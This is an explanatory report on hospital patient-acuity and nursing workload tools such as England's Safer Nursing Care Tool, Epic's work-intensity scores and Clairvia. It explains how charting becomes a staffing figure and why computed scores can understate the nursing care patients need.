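# Oversight of Patient-Acuity Algorithms in Hospitals

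## What patient acuity is and why hospitals score it

Patient acuity is how sick a hospital patient is, or how much nursing care the patient needs. Hospitals score it because it differs widely between patients and changes from one shift to the next, while the supply of nurses is limited. The scores help managers decide how many nurses a ward should have, clinicians decide whom to watch closely, and emergency departments decide whom to see first. An acuity tool is any software or scale that produces such a score. Nurses once filled in most of these scales on paper, but in many hospitals software now computes the score from the electronic health record (EHR), the patient's digital chart. Nurses at several hospitals say the computed scores are too low.

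### Severity of illness and need for nursing time

The Open University's *Welsh Levels of Care E-Learning Program Glossary*, part of a course for nurses in Wales, gives acuity two attributes, severity and intensity. Severity is the patient's physical and psychological state. Intensity covers the nursing the patient needs, its complexity and the workload it creates.

Severity of illness and the need for nursing time often rise together. A patient on a ventilator, for example, is gravely ill and occupies a nurse for most of a shift. But a patient can be high on one and low on the other. A 55-year-old man with a dangerous heart rhythm is high on severity because his heart could stop without warning, yet he washes, eats and walks to the bathroom by himself, and his nurse mainly watches a monitor and gives him his medicines. An 84-year-old woman with dementia whose pulse, breathing and blood pressure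 are all normal is low on severity, but she needs far more of the nurse's time because she tries to climb out of bed, pulls at her drip and cannot eat unless somebody sits with her.

England's Safer Nursing Care Tool (SNCT) quantifies this difference. Shelford Group's *Safer Nursing Care Tool Implementation Resource Pack* (2017) contains the 2013 edition, which gives an unstable, acutely ill patient a weight of 1.39 and a stable patient who depends on nurses for most daily activities a weight of 1.72. The weight is the number of full-time posts, or whole-time equivalents (WTE), that a ward should employ for each such patient. The dependent group includes confused patients who need constant supervision, so the woman with dementia would account for about 24 percent more staff than the man with the heart rhythm. NHS England's *Safer nursing care tool* page lists a 2023 update and describes all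 earlier versions for adult wards as invalid. The newer edition places still more emphasis on dependence. CHFT's *Changes to Safecare categories to match SNCT from Monday 1 April 2024* (2024), a notice to staff at an English hospital trust, introduces separate levels for patients who need one member of staff, or two, at all times.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Hospital personnel perspectives on factors influencing acute care patient outcomes* agreed that the intensity of care often does not follow from the diagnosis or the assigned acuity, and gave aggressive behavior as an example. They said this mismatch made staffing needs hard to predict.

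"Acuity" has long meant both severity of illness and nursing workload, and sometimes one instrument has measured both. *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians' Cognitive Load* reports that the Therapeutic Intervention Scoring System of the 1970s was used for both purposes. Counting treatments works tolerably for both in intensive care, where the sickest patients receive the most treatments, but it works badly for a patient with dementia who receives few treatments and a great deal of care. *Patient-Related Complexity of Care in Healthcare Organizations* presents an Italian model that avoids this problem by scoring clinical instability and dependence on care separately. Staff rate dependence from 1 to 4 on each of eight dimensions, including nutrition, hygiene and mobility. A total of 24 or more out of 32 means high dependence, and a matrix combines this result with the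 instability rating.

### Three families of acuity tool

Workload scores estimate how much nursing time a patient will need in a given period. Many of the tools that produce them are patient classification systems, which sort patients by level of care need to set staffing. Charge nurses, who run a unit during a shift and assign patients to nurses, use the scores, as do the managers who set budgets. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between deciding how many nurses a ward should employ and deciding how many to deploy on the next shift. Managers also use the scores to review whether past staffing was adequate.

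In a Swedish study, for example, care teams on five wards rated each of their patients from 1 to 3 for basic care and again for advanced care (Dellesjö, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*). The teams did this after every day and evening shift, which took three to five minutes, and posted the result on the ward whiteboard with colored magnets.

An early warning score estimates the risk that an inpatient will soon deteriorate. A high score prompts bedside nurses and doctors to check the patient more often, call for a senior review or arrange a move to intensive care. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) adds points for measurements such as breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and level of consciousness. *Perceived Satisfaction, Quality of Care, and Enablement Among Patients Receiving Acute Care*, a study of hospitals in Taiwan, describes patients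 with a total below 5 as relatively stable and a total between 5 and 7 as a reason for referral.

Emergency triage tools sort patients on arrival, commonly into five levels of urgency. The triage nurse assigns or confirms the level, and the emergency team uses it to decide who sees a doctor first and who can wait. Clinicians call it undertriage when a patient receives a less urgent level than their condition warrants.

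The families overlap in practice. In the 2013 edition of the SNCT, an early warning score within the normal range is one indicator of the lowest staffing level, and a score that has reached the trigger point is one indicator of the level for unstable patients. An early warning score that is too low can therefore also lower the staffing estimate.

### Fixed ratios and staffing by acuity

A nurse-to-patient ratio limits how many patients one nurse may have. With a limit of six, a ward of 24 patients must have at least four nurses, whether all 24 can look after themselves or half of them need help with every meal. Anyone can check compliance by counting, but patients on the same ward, even with the same diagnosis, can need very different amounts of care, as Dellesjö and colleagues point out. Staffing by acuity bases the number of nurses on an estimate of the patients' needs, so the number rises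 and falls with those needs but also depends on the quality of the estimate.

Nurse-to-patient ratios also reflect a rough judgment of need, because they usually differ by type of unit. Mayo (2026), who studies health care teams at Carnegie Mellon University, describes contract talks at a Pittsburgh maternity hospital where nurses want a cap on patients per nurse. The professional standard for that setting is one nurse for every patient in active labor.

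Some laws combine the two approaches. California sets minimum ratios and, as Griffiths and colleagues note, also requires hospitals to use a system that measures individual patients' needs to identify when a unit needs more nurses than the minimum. Massachusetts included acuity-adjusted staffing in its law on intensive care units, according to American Nurse's *Acuity-Adjusted Staffing* (2016). Where the law sets a minimum ratio, a low workload score cannot reduce a unit's staffing below it, but can still leave the unit without the extra nurse that the law intended for its neediest patients. Where there is no minimum, the score may be a charge nurse's main argument for any given number of nurses.

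### From paper forms to computed scores

Patient classification has been common in hospitals since the early 1960s, according to *Nursing Patient Classification Systems to Assess Pediatric Patients' Nursing Complexity*. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 1973 review with a bibliography of more than 1,000 studies and a 1982 British review that identified over 400 systems for determining staffing.

Under the 2013 SNCT instructions, senior ward nurses went from bed to bed at 3 p.m., Monday to Friday, and gave each patient a level. They repeated this for at least 20 days, at least twice a year, to help decide how many nurses the ward should employ. Hospitals have since begun using the same levels daily. Staff at CHFT, for example, report them three times a day. Software can replace this separate rating with a score computed from the vital signs, medication orders and nursing assessments already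 in the EHR, and update it whenever the chart changes.

Supporters of computed scores saw them as a way to remove subjectivity. American Nurse described the earlier systems as extra work with subjective results and the newer scores as "objective, valid, and reliable". The research of the time did not justify this much confidence. Griffiths and colleagues reviewed the literature up to the end of 2018 and found no evidence to support choosing any particular staffing tool.

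Many acuity tools apply fixed rules, so their scores can be computed automatically without artificial intelligence. People choose the items and the points in advance, and the same entries always give the same total. The SNCT, the Swedish tool and NEWS2 all work this way, as does the scale in Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *HSP Adult in patient tool and Small Wards Data Capture template* (2026). On that scale, fewer than 8 points means a patient is independent and more than 22 means a patient is highly dependent. A separate top rating is for patients who need one-to-one observation because they might harm themselves or others. *Wearable sensors in patient acuity assessment in critical care* explains that the established severity scores of intensive care, such as APACHE and SOFA, also rest on fixed thresholds.

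Machine learning replaces the chosen points with a statistical model. Developers supply records of past patients and their outcomes, and an algorithm calculates how much weight to give each item. This approach is most familiar from newer early warning and triage tools, though developers also apply it to workload. Mayo calls current real-time predictions of nursing need imperfect. A nurse can recalculate a fixed-rule score by hand and see which entry lowered it, but she usually cannot do this with a machine-learning model.

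### Why errors in either direction matter

The concern about underestimates rests largely on research into understaffing. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) linked daily rosters to 626,313 admissions on 185 adult units in four English hospital trusts. The study counted understaffed days in the first five days of each stay, defining a day as understaffed when nursing hours per patient fell below the ward's own average. After adjustment for the patients' own risk, each day short of registered nurses was associated with an 8 percent higher hazard of death within 30 days of admission. The effect compounds in the model, so five such days would mean a hazard about 46 percent higher. The study estimates that ending understaffing among both registered nurses and support staff would have avoided 6,527 of 31,885 deaths,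 at a staff cost of £197 per admission.

Most of that benefit would go to patients who did not look the sickest. In separate estimates, ending understaffing would have saved 141 lives among patients with an early warning score of 5 or more on admission, and 4,902 among those who scored below 5. The groups are hard to compare directly, according to the study, but the estimates are evidence against sending extra nurses only where severity scores are high.

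*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in Japan, using data from 77,289 admissions to 82 wards. Patients whose ward fell below its median staffing during their stay had 22 percent higher odds of dying in hospital than patients whose ward did not. Among 28,846 matched pairs of similar patients, 3.1 percent died in the understaffed group and 2.8 percent in the other. The link appeared for day-shift shortages but not for evening or night shortages, perhaps partly because of limited statistical power.

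Both teams measured understaffing against each ward's usual staffing level, and Morioka and colleagues concede that this can make chronic shortage look normal. If an acuity tool scores workload too low every day, the ward's usual staffing may become too low as well, and neither team's method would count the shortage.

*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a Spanish study, compares available nursing hours with the hours patients were estimated to need. It covers 183,085 inpatients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia in 2016 and 2017. Patients needed an average of 4.5 nursing hours a day by the acuity measure, and 2.6 hours were available. The risk of death was 59 percent lower where staffing covered more than 90 percent of the need. A difference this large calls for caution, because some of it may come from illness that the adjustment did not capture. Sicker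 patients tend to need more hours, which lowers their coverage, and they are also more likely to die.

All of this research is observational, and none of these teams tested whether an erroneous score had caused a shortage. A score that is too low is more likely to lead to harm when a hospital staffs closely to it, as happens where managers treat the score as the target.

Overestimating acuity also causes harm. A hospital has a fixed number of nurses on any shift, so a nurse sent to a unit with an inflated score often comes from another unit. Saville and colleagues note that such moves are difficult when every ward already has low baseline staffing. Inflation also makes the score less informative. American Nurse reported that under older systems, nurse leaders hesitated to adjust staffing when every patient had "high needs". Early warning scores that are too high cause false alarms, which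 take doctors and nurses away from other patients.

### Sensitivity, AUROC and calibration

Three measures describe different kinds of accuracy, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose two early warning tools each estimate the risk of deterioration for the same ten patients, two of whom deteriorate, and each tool triggers an alert when the estimated risk reaches 50 percent.

| Patients | Risk by tool A | Risk by tool B | Deteriorated |
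|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Adams | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| Ms. Brown | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Mr. Clark | 30% | 15% | No |
| Seven others | 10% each | 5% each | No |

Sensitivity is the share of sick or high-need patients whom a tool identifies. Tool A triggers an alert only for Mr. Adams, one of the two patients who deteriorated, so its sensitivity is 50 percent. Tool B triggers no alerts, so its sensitivity is zero.

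AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a tool ranks patients. It is the probability that the tool ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the two patients who deteriorated with each of the eight who did not makes 16 pairs. Tool A orders 15 of them correctly, all except Ms. Brown and Mr. Clark, so its AUROC is 0.94. Tool B has the same AUROC because its numbers are half of Tool A's, which leaves the order unchanged.

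Calibration is how closely predicted values match observed ones across the range of the score. Tool A's risks add up to 1.8 expected deteriorations, close to the two that occurred. Tool B's add up to 0.9, less than half the actual number. With real data, an evaluator would compare predicted and observed values separately for low, middle and high scores, since errors at the two ends can cancel in the total.

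A hospital could fix tool B's alerts by lowering the threshold to 25 percent, which would catch Mr. Adams again. A workload score can't be fixed as easily, because managers use the number of hours itself. *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) reports that different staffing tools can give highly correlated results but widely different estimates of how many staff the same patients need. In one case, a new system's estimate for low-acuity wards was double that of the system already in use.

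## How charting becomes a workload score and a number of nurses

Most of the data behind a workload score comes from entries that nurses make during routine care. A nurse uses the EHR to record a wound dressing, a dose of insulin or a risk of falling. Software reads the entries, using fixed rules or a statistical model, and gives the patient points or a level. The hospital converts the points or level into hours of care, adds up the hours for everyone on the unit, compares the total with its budget and rounds to whole nurses. The charge nurse then divides the patients among the nurses on duty. In England, however, nurses often choose the level themselves, and some American hospitals give charge nurses the points without converting them into hours.

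### The basic calculation

The number of nurses follows from one formula:

nurses needed = sum of hours per patient ÷ shift length

In an invented example, a unit has 20 patients on a 12-hour shift. Fourteen need 2.4 hours of nursing each and six need 3.6 hours each, for a total of 55.2 hours, or 4.6 nurses. The hospital rounds up to five, and each nurse has four patients. If the tool instead rates all 20 patients at 2.4 hours, the total is 48 hours, or exactly four nurses, and each nurse has five patients.

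The tool has left out 13 percent of the work, but the unit has lost 20 percent of its nurses, because rounding to a whole number of nurses can turn a small difference in hours into a difference of one nurse. The rounding rule also determines how many mistakes it takes to reduce the staffing by one nurse.

| High-need patients scored too low | Total hours | Nurses before rounding | Rounded up | Rounded to the nearest |
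|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| One | 54.0 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 52.8 | 4.4 | 5 | 4 |
| All six | 48.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |

A charge nurse who knows which six patients need more care can spread them among the nurses, but she cannot make up the missing hours. With four nurses on a 12-hour shift, the most even split gives two nurses 13.2 hours of work each and the other two 14.4 hours each. If she relies on the scores alone, all 20 patients look alike, and one nurse could get five of the six high-need patients, or 18 hours of work.

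The formula counts the whole shift as time for care, so the hours per patient must already allow for breaks and handovers. Otherwise, the result depends on where those hours come from, which varies widely between tools.

### Points and minutes built into the health record

Epic, whose electronic health record many American hospitals use, supplies ready-made rules for scoring what it calls work intensity. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores and Nurse Perceptions* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool ran on six units of an academic medical center in Oregon. The tool gives each patient points under many rules, which cover assessments, admissions and discharges, medications, risks, activities of daily living, wounds, lines, drains and airways. It uses doctors' orders and nurses' entries to work out how often a task occurs.

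The points have no unit of measurement and no maximum. A nurse's score is the sum of her patients' scores, and the EHR can calculate it automatically if nurses record their patient assignments in it. Nurses at the Oregon hospital did not record them consistently, so the research team matched scores to paper assignment sheets and added them by hand. The average total per nurse was 554 points in adult acute care, 328 in medical intensive care and 96 in labor and delivery. A labor nurse presumably has more than a sixth of the work of an acute care nurse, so a total means little until the hospital compares it with other totals from the same unit.

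Epic does not publish its full set of rules or the points each one adds, so an outsider cannot recompute a score. Womack and colleagues list the kinds of care that count, but not how many points a drain or a wound adds. Hospitals can also change the rules to suit local practice, so the same score at two hospitals may represent different amounts of work. They tend to make few changes, because custom rules can mean extra work at each software upgrade.

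A change in charting can disrupt the score even when patients' needs stay the same. Asante, a health system in Oregon, began using Epic's workload tool for assignments in October 2020. During the COVID surge of 2021, Asante's staff switched to disaster charting, an emergency form of documentation. Asante's *After a pause, the workload intensity forecaster returns* explains that most of the tool's values came directly from charting, so the group improving the tool paused its work.

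Sentara Health, which runs 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, built its own tool and has described it more openly. In *Nursing Workload Tool to Assist With Unit Staffing*, an interview by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, project coordinator Kelsey Jones explains how the team assigned minutes to each task. Nurses from each type of unit first listed their tasks. The team then asked nurses across the system how long each task took, including gathering supplies and charting afterwards. It surveyed about 2,000 nurses for medical-surgical units alone. Experienced clinicians reviewed the answers and set a final time for each task, which programmers linked to a specific place in the EHR. When a nurse charts the task there, the software counts the assigned minutes, and an equation converts them into a workload score.

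Sentara's team broke complicated tasks into parts. For a catheter in the pulmonary artery, it counts insertion, maintenance, removal and each set of pressure readings separately rather than assigning a flat 60 minutes per shift, so the score rises when an unstable patient needs more readings. Healthcare IT News' *Sentara Health team creates nursing tool to more evenly distribute workload* reports that the hospitals also converted the scores into nursing hours per patient day and compared these with a preset figure. A hospital can make this comparison with Epic's raw points only after deciding how many points equal an hour.

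Sentara's minutes come from nurses' recollections of their own work. A research team at a large hospital in China measured the time directly for *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward* (2026). Two trained observers timed each nursing activity seven times with stopwatches, and the team used the average. Direct timing avoids errors of memory, but an average still gives the same number of minutes to a patient who swallows tablets easily and one who needs persuading to take each tablet.

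Some hospitals sort the points into bands before using them. *Measuring patient acuity and nursing care needs in South Korea* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Asan Medical Center in Seoul that scores 125 items automatically from the EHR, and a national scale for general wards that divides patients into four groups (1 to 10 points, 11 to 20, 21 to 30, and 31 or more). Banding makes scores easier to use but discards detail. If each group has a fixed number of hours, a patient with 11 points counts the same as one with 20, but one more point would move the second patient up a group.

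### The Safer Nursing Care Tool

Nurses who use England's SNCT match each patient to a written description, so the level reflects their judgment of the patient and does not depend on what is in the chart. Meredith, Saville and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*, set out the five levels of the edition they studied:

- Level 0: stable patients whose needs an ordinary ward can meet.
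- Level 1a: acutely ill patients who need intervention or are more likely to deteriorate.
- Level 1b: stable patients who depend more heavily on nurses.
- Level 2: unstable patients who need specialized care.
- Level 3: patients who need support for several organs.

Each level's whole-time-equivalent (WTE) weight, called a multiplier, comes from observation of wards and includes an allowance for annual leave and sickness. The multipliers for admission units, where patients come and go more quickly, are about 10 percent higher. Adding up the multipliers for every patient on the ward gives the number of posts it should have.

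The tool's posts include an extra 22 percent for holidays, study and sick leave, so they must be converted to hours of care before the tool can be used for a single day. Griffiths and colleagues multiplied the posts by a 37.5-hour week and removed the extra 22 percent. The 2013 weights assign a level 1b patient 1.72 posts, or 64.5 paid hours a week. That is 9.2 paid hours a day, of which about 7.6 are actual care. The same steps give about 6.1 hours of care a day for a level 1a patient, at 1.39 posts. These hours include both registered nurses and nursing assistants, and the hospital decides the mix.

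Meredith and colleagues report an average of 1.64 posts per patient for 42 wards in one hospital. At that rate, a ward of 20 patients would require 32.8 posts. That works out at 144 hours of care a day, or an average of six staff on duty at any moment.

Constant supervision of one patient takes 24 hours of staff time a day, more than three times what level 1b provides. The edition that Griffiths and colleagues used did not directly account for patients who need constant supervision, but the newer levels for one-to-one and two-to-one care do.

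Meredith and colleagues estimate that three ratings a day on a 30-bed ward can take a senior nurse up to half an hour, plus time for data entry. To save that time, they built a statistical model that estimates a ward's workload from records the hospital already has, including patients' ages, diagnoses, transfers between wards and early warning scores on admission. They trained the model on three quarters of the nurses' ward ratings and tested it on the rest. The model can therefore reproduce the nurses' ratings, but it provides no independent check on whether they were right.

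### Clairvia

Clairvia is staffing software that Oracle acquired when it bought the EHR company Cerner in 2022. Most public information about its design comes from Cerner's help pages, last updated in 2019, and hospitals' training guides. Clairvia has two linked parts: Outcomes-Driven Acuity, which gives each patient an acuity level, and Demand Manager, which converts the levels into hours and staff.

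The acuity level is usually based on the Nursing Outcomes Classification, a standard list of patient outcomes developed by the University of Iowa. According to *Clairvia* (2021), Children's Minnesota's guide for charge nurses, the software there uses 16 outcomes and compares each patient with a healthy child outside the hospital. It takes data from nursing assessments, intravenous medications, laboratory results and care plans.

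The software first rates individual chart entries from 1 to 5, where 5 is closest to normal. Northern Light Health's *Patient Assessment Acuity Audits* (2025), written for nurses who check the scores at the Maine health system, gives the example of flushing a central line with saline. Flushing is routine, but the entry gets a 2 because having a central line is a departure from normal. Related entries form an indicator, and several indicators, weighted by importance, form an outcome.

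Northern Light Health's *ClinDoc Assessment by Patient Report* (2025) says that the software looks back up to 24 hours if nobody has charted anything new for an indicator, and that it cannot read free text. Cerner's help page *Completing Patient Assessments* says that the software marks an outcome "Does Not Apply" when it receives no data for it.

The ratings produce an overall score between 1.00 and 5.00, and the hospital divides this range into levels. In the example in Cerner's *Configuring Outcomes-Driven Acuity*, one level covers scores from 3.30 up to 3.72, and a registered nurse can care for four patients at that level. A Cerner consultant sets the patient-to-nurse ratio for each level so that the resulting hours match the unit's expected hours per patient day. The consultant also marks the level that represents the unit's average patient.

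Those expected hours come from the unit's budget. The help page *How Demand Manager Calculates Staffing Levels* gives the example of a unit budgeted for 22 patients and 176 hours of care a day, or 8 hours per patient. Admissions, transfers and discharges account for 0.65 of the 8 hours. The software subtracts that time, leaving 7.35 hours, and adds it back only when a patient arrives or leaves. The page describes the result as "budget neutral".

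Subtracting that time reduces the six registered nurses budgeted for the day shift to 5.52, or one for every 3.99 patients. Each patient therefore receives about 15 minutes of a registered nurse's time per hour, or 2 hours over an eight-hour shift. If the unit has 18 patients and none arrive or leave, the target is 36.18 hours, or 4.52 registered nurses. The original budget, scaled to 18 patients, would have provided 4.91.

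This example has a single acuity level. With several levels, the software assigns more hours to sicker patients than to the average patient and fewer to healthier ones, so an unusually sick group can push the target above the budget. But the average patient's hours still come from the budget. If the budget was too small when the hospital set up the software, the target will be too small, even if every patient's acuity level is correct. Sentara's surveys and the SNCT's ward observations are at least attempts to measure care independently of a hospital's budget.

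Cerner's public help pages explain in detail how hours are calculated but leave out much of what determines a patient's level, including the catalog that links chart entries to ratings and the formula that combines the outcomes into one score. The bands and ratios vary by unit, so checking a unit's target would also require its local settings.

### From a target to an assignment

Managers compare the target with the staff they have scheduled and budgeted. *Interpreting Target/Schedule Page Data* describes a Clairvia graph that plots all three hour by hour. Hospitals can set a minimum number of staff that applies even when the calculated demand is lower. They can also keep the target within a state's legal limit on patients per nurse.

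Staff can add hours by hand for needs the calculation misses. In one of the page's examples, the target for 20 patients is five registered nurses and two nursing assistants. One patient is at extreme risk of falling and needs an assistant at the bedside constantly, so the charge nurse records an event that raises the target to three assistants.

Managers can also compare past staffing with the target. Northern Light Health's *Productivity for Demand and Outcomes driven Acuity* divides the target hours by the hours staff actually worked. A result between 95 and 105 percent is acceptable. A result above 105 percent suggests too few staff, one between 85 and 95 percent calls for review, and one below 85 percent counts as costly overstaffing.

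In the invented unit, these cut-offs give a better rating to staffing based on the wrong score. With correct scores and five nurses, the result is 55.2 divided by 60, or 92 percent, and the shift is marked for review as possibly overstaffed. With the low scores and four nurses, the result is 100 percent, although the patients actually need 115 percent of the hours worked. If the charge nurse had distrusted the low scores and kept a fifth nurse, the report would show 80 percent and label the shift overstaffed.

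Hospitals differ in how much the score affects the number of nurses. At Children's Minnesota, charge nurses use a staffing matrix to determine the number. They consider Clairvia's score when assigning nurses to patients, along with room location, staff experience and whether a nurse already knows the patient. Managers there use the software to follow trends in staffing and acuity. At Sentara, scores have influenced the staffing grids that set the number of nurses on each unit. According to AACN's interview, high scores in a cardiac surgery intensive care unit helped justify moving the unit to a different grid.

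Hospitals that use Epic describe both purposes, staffing and assignments. Kaiser Permanente's *Enhancing care precision with EPIC Validation leadership* presents the scores as a guide to staffing levels but does not explain how points become a number of nurses. Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, introduced its scores as help with assignments, and its *Workload Score Column Now Available* tells charge nurses that the score does not replace their clinical discretion. Houston Methodist later tested an assignment screen that can show the workload score beside isolation status, expected discharge date, and scores for deterioration and sepsis, according to its *New Nursing Assignment Wizard to Start Pilot Testing*.

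### How often scores refresh, and why hospitals use them for the next shift

Epic's scores change as staff add to the chart. Sentara recalculates its scores every two hours. Clairvia imports charting every four hours at Northern Light Health and collects scores six times a day at Children's Minnesota. *Geographic Rounding on Young Adults With Childhood-Onset Chronic Conditions* (2026) describes a proprietary tool that produces hourly scores. A faster refresh helps only if nurses chart promptly, and Jones says charting in real time is still a struggle at Sentara.

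Whatever the interval, hospitals use the score to staff the next shift. They have little choice, since that shift has no charting yet and the staffing office needs time to call someone in or move a nurse from another unit. The shortcut is also reasonable, because most of the patients will still be there in a few hours, and a patient who needed help with eating and washing this morning will probably need it tonight. Orders also show some of the work ahead, such as a transfusion due this evening. The tool in the geographic rounding study counts active orders and expected tasks as well as recent documentation.

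The delay can still be long. At Children's Minnesota, charge nurses submit final staffing numbers at 4:15 a.m., presumably for the day shift, which runs from 7 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. The latest acuity score available then is from 1 a.m., so it is more than 14 hours old by the end of the shift. It does not reflect later changes, such as a patient becoming confused at 5 a.m.

Clairvia projects workload for the next 36 hours by carrying forward the current patients' needs, allowing for differences between day and night, and adding the work of planned discharges, so charge nurses at Children's Minnesota have to update discharge times before submitting their numbers. The calculated projection leaves out expected admissions and transfers in, though staff there can enter a future arrival by hand. If a ward discharges six patients in the morning and fills the beds by evening, the calculated projection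 would show fewer evening patients than the nurses will have. Beyond 36 hours, the software uses the unit's average for the same day and time over the past six weeks.

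## Why a workload score can come out too low

A workload score is too low when a patient needs more nursing time than the score allows. Sometimes this happens because a chart entry is missing or arrives after the staffing decision. In other cases, the model or formula that turns the entries into hours and posts is wrong, and a ward can be understaffed even if every nurse charts perfectly. Most of these errors are largest on busy shifts and on wards with patients who need unusually large amounts of care.

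### Care charted late or never

Software that scores patients from the EHR can count a task only after somebody records it. When a patient deteriorates, the nurse stays at the bedside and charts later, so entries are most likely to be missing when the workload is highest.

If a patient at Children's Minnesota starts bleeding at 11 p.m. and the nurse doesn't chart the next few hours of care until 3 a.m., the 1 a.m. score still describes the patient before the bleed. That score is the last one before charge nurses submit the day shift's numbers, so that shift's staffing doesn't account for the bleed. Late charting can also make a score overstate the needs of a patient who has just improved, but an improving patient rarely keeps the nurse too busy to chart.

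The union National Nurses United, in *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, objects that acuity scores depend on charting in real time, "which we know is rarely possible". The union campaigns against this software and offers no measurements of the delay. Hospital researchers McMahon, Plate and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload*, which uses records from eight wards of the University Hospital Zürich in Switzerland. Nurses there log each activity in the LEP system, which assigns it a standard time that they can usually change. They are supposed to record all patient care, but the researchers say they often do not, because of high workload, lack of time and incomplete adherence to documentation rules. The team did not measure how much was missing.

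An acuity tool that treats an empty field as a normal finding would also lower its scores. A similar choice lowered the share of high workload ratings in a study at another Swiss hospital, where nurses rated their own workload after each shift and 25 percent of the ratings were missing. In *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover*, Ketzer, Musy and colleagues (2026) counted missing ratings as "not high" in their main analysis, which put the share of high ratings at 23 percent, compared with 31 percent among the ratings nurses entered. The choice made almost no difference to the associations the team was studying.

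### Work that leaves no entry

A nurse who watches a confused patient for an hour and prevents a fall may have nothing to chart except a routine check. Paula Agosto, chief nursing officer at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, described her years in critical care to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication: "I wasn't always doing something physically, but I was always watching". A nurse may also record teaching a patient to inject insulin, or comforting a frightened patient, only in a free-text note, which Clairvia cannot read.

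The record includes other work but understates it. Before giving chemotherapy, a nurse checks the drug and dose with a colleague and puts on protective clothing, and afterwards she watches for a reaction. The medication record may show only that she gave one dose, as it would for an antibiotic. Unless the tool has a separate item for chemotherapy, it allows the same number of minutes for both.

Even a well-chosen average can be too low for a particular ward. Griffiths and colleagues cite Belgian research in which the middle half of the times for settling a bedridden patient ran from 5 to almost 26 minutes. Quick and slow cases may cancel out on a ward with a mix of patients, but not on one where most patients are confused or in pain and nearly all of them take longer than average.

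Tools often account for work away from the bedside, such as planning care and writing notes, by adding a fixed percentage to direct care time. That percentage does not rise when a nurse spends two hours arranging a complicated discharge. Griffiths and colleagues found some evidence that otherwise similar tools estimate a higher need when they count more aspects of care. In one comparison, a tool that took account of acuity and dependence estimated a need for six more hours of care a day than a fixed allowance per patient did. The higher figure is not necessarily right, but simpler tools would produce this pattern if they left work out.

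### Admissions and discharges during a shift

If a ward starts a shift with 20 patients, then discharges five and admits five others, a count at the start or end of the shift gives 20, but the nurses cared for 25. Each of the five new patients also needed a first assessment, a set of orders and an explanation of what would happen next. Griffiths and colleagues point out that patient categories cannot easily capture this work, because an admission happens at one moment while the patient's category stays the same.

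Clairvia adds time for arrivals and departures, and the SNCT gives admission units higher weights. Both adjustments partly account for patient turnover, but the SNCT weights do not raise the score of a general ward on an unusually busy afternoon.

Ketzer and colleagues analyzed 42,035 shifts worked by 131 registered nurses on five internal medicine units between 2015 and 2019. The odds that a nurse rated the workload as high rose by 29 percent with each patient who arrived during the shift, after adjustment for staffing, patient numbers and other illnesses. At that rate, three arrivals would roughly double the odds. Each departure raised the odds by only 2 percent, possibly because patients who are about to leave need less care. The study excluded patients who stayed less than 24 hours, so it may have missed some of the most demanding turnover.

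These ratings are subjective and varied much more between individual nurses than between units, but they did rise with hours worked. Nurses who worked more than ten hours had about eight times the odds of reporting a high workload as those who worked eight to nine. The team also trained a machine-learning model to predict the ratings from staffing, patient numbers, comorbidity and turnover. Its AUROC on new data was 0.59, not much better than chance, so these routine records contained little information about how heavy a shift felt.

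### Old shortages learned as normal need

Suppose a ward's patients need 60 hours of nursing a day, but for years the hospital has provided only 50. The nurses leave ten hours of care undone, and the chart doesn't record them. A model trained on these records predicts 50 hours, the hospital staffs for 50, and next year's records again show 50. The prediction looks accurate because the evaluator compares it with recorded hours.

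The Zürich project could have made this error. McMahon and colleagues trained models on data from 2017 to 2020 to forecast each shift's workload 72 hours ahead, and tested the best one on data from 2021. Its average error was 259 minutes per shift, compared with 345 for a forecast that workload would stay the same. The model relied mainly on past averages for the type of shift and the ward, and did not take into account how many nurses had been on duty. The researchers concede that it predicts "recorded workload rather than the actual required workload", and suggest developing models that estimate workload under different staffing levels. They did not investigate whether the wards had been short of nurses, so the study does not show that understaffing lowered this model's forecasts.

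Because the model relied on averages, it was also poor at forecasting busy shifts. Workload rose by at least six hours, or about one nurse, in 1,646 of the test cases, and the model predicted 403 of these increases, or 24.5 percent. It predicted 37.9 percent of the equivalent decreases. When it missed a change, it usually forecast that little would change, and it almost never forecast a change in the wrong direction.

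People make the same mistake without software. Griffiths and colleagues report ample evidence that past staffing levels anchor people's views of how many nurses a ward needs. As a safeguard, managers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia compare actual hours of care with the budget every month and treat a unit that runs below budget as a sign that it is not delivering care as planned, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital that treated the same figure as proof of lower need would build the shortage into its next budget.

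### A model trained on nurses' ratings

Meredith and colleagues trained their model on nurses' SNCT ratings instead of recorded hours. A nurse can rate a patient as highly dependent even when the ward lacks the staff to provide the care, so past shortages affect these ratings less than they affect recorded hours.

The ratings came from one English hospital trust between February 2017 and February 2020. They gave only the number of patients at each level, so the team matched them to admission records by ward and time. The model's inputs were therefore averages and proportions for the whole ward, such as the share of patients with dementia or delirium. The team kept the 48,493 of 71,027 ward ratings where the patient counts in the two sources matched.

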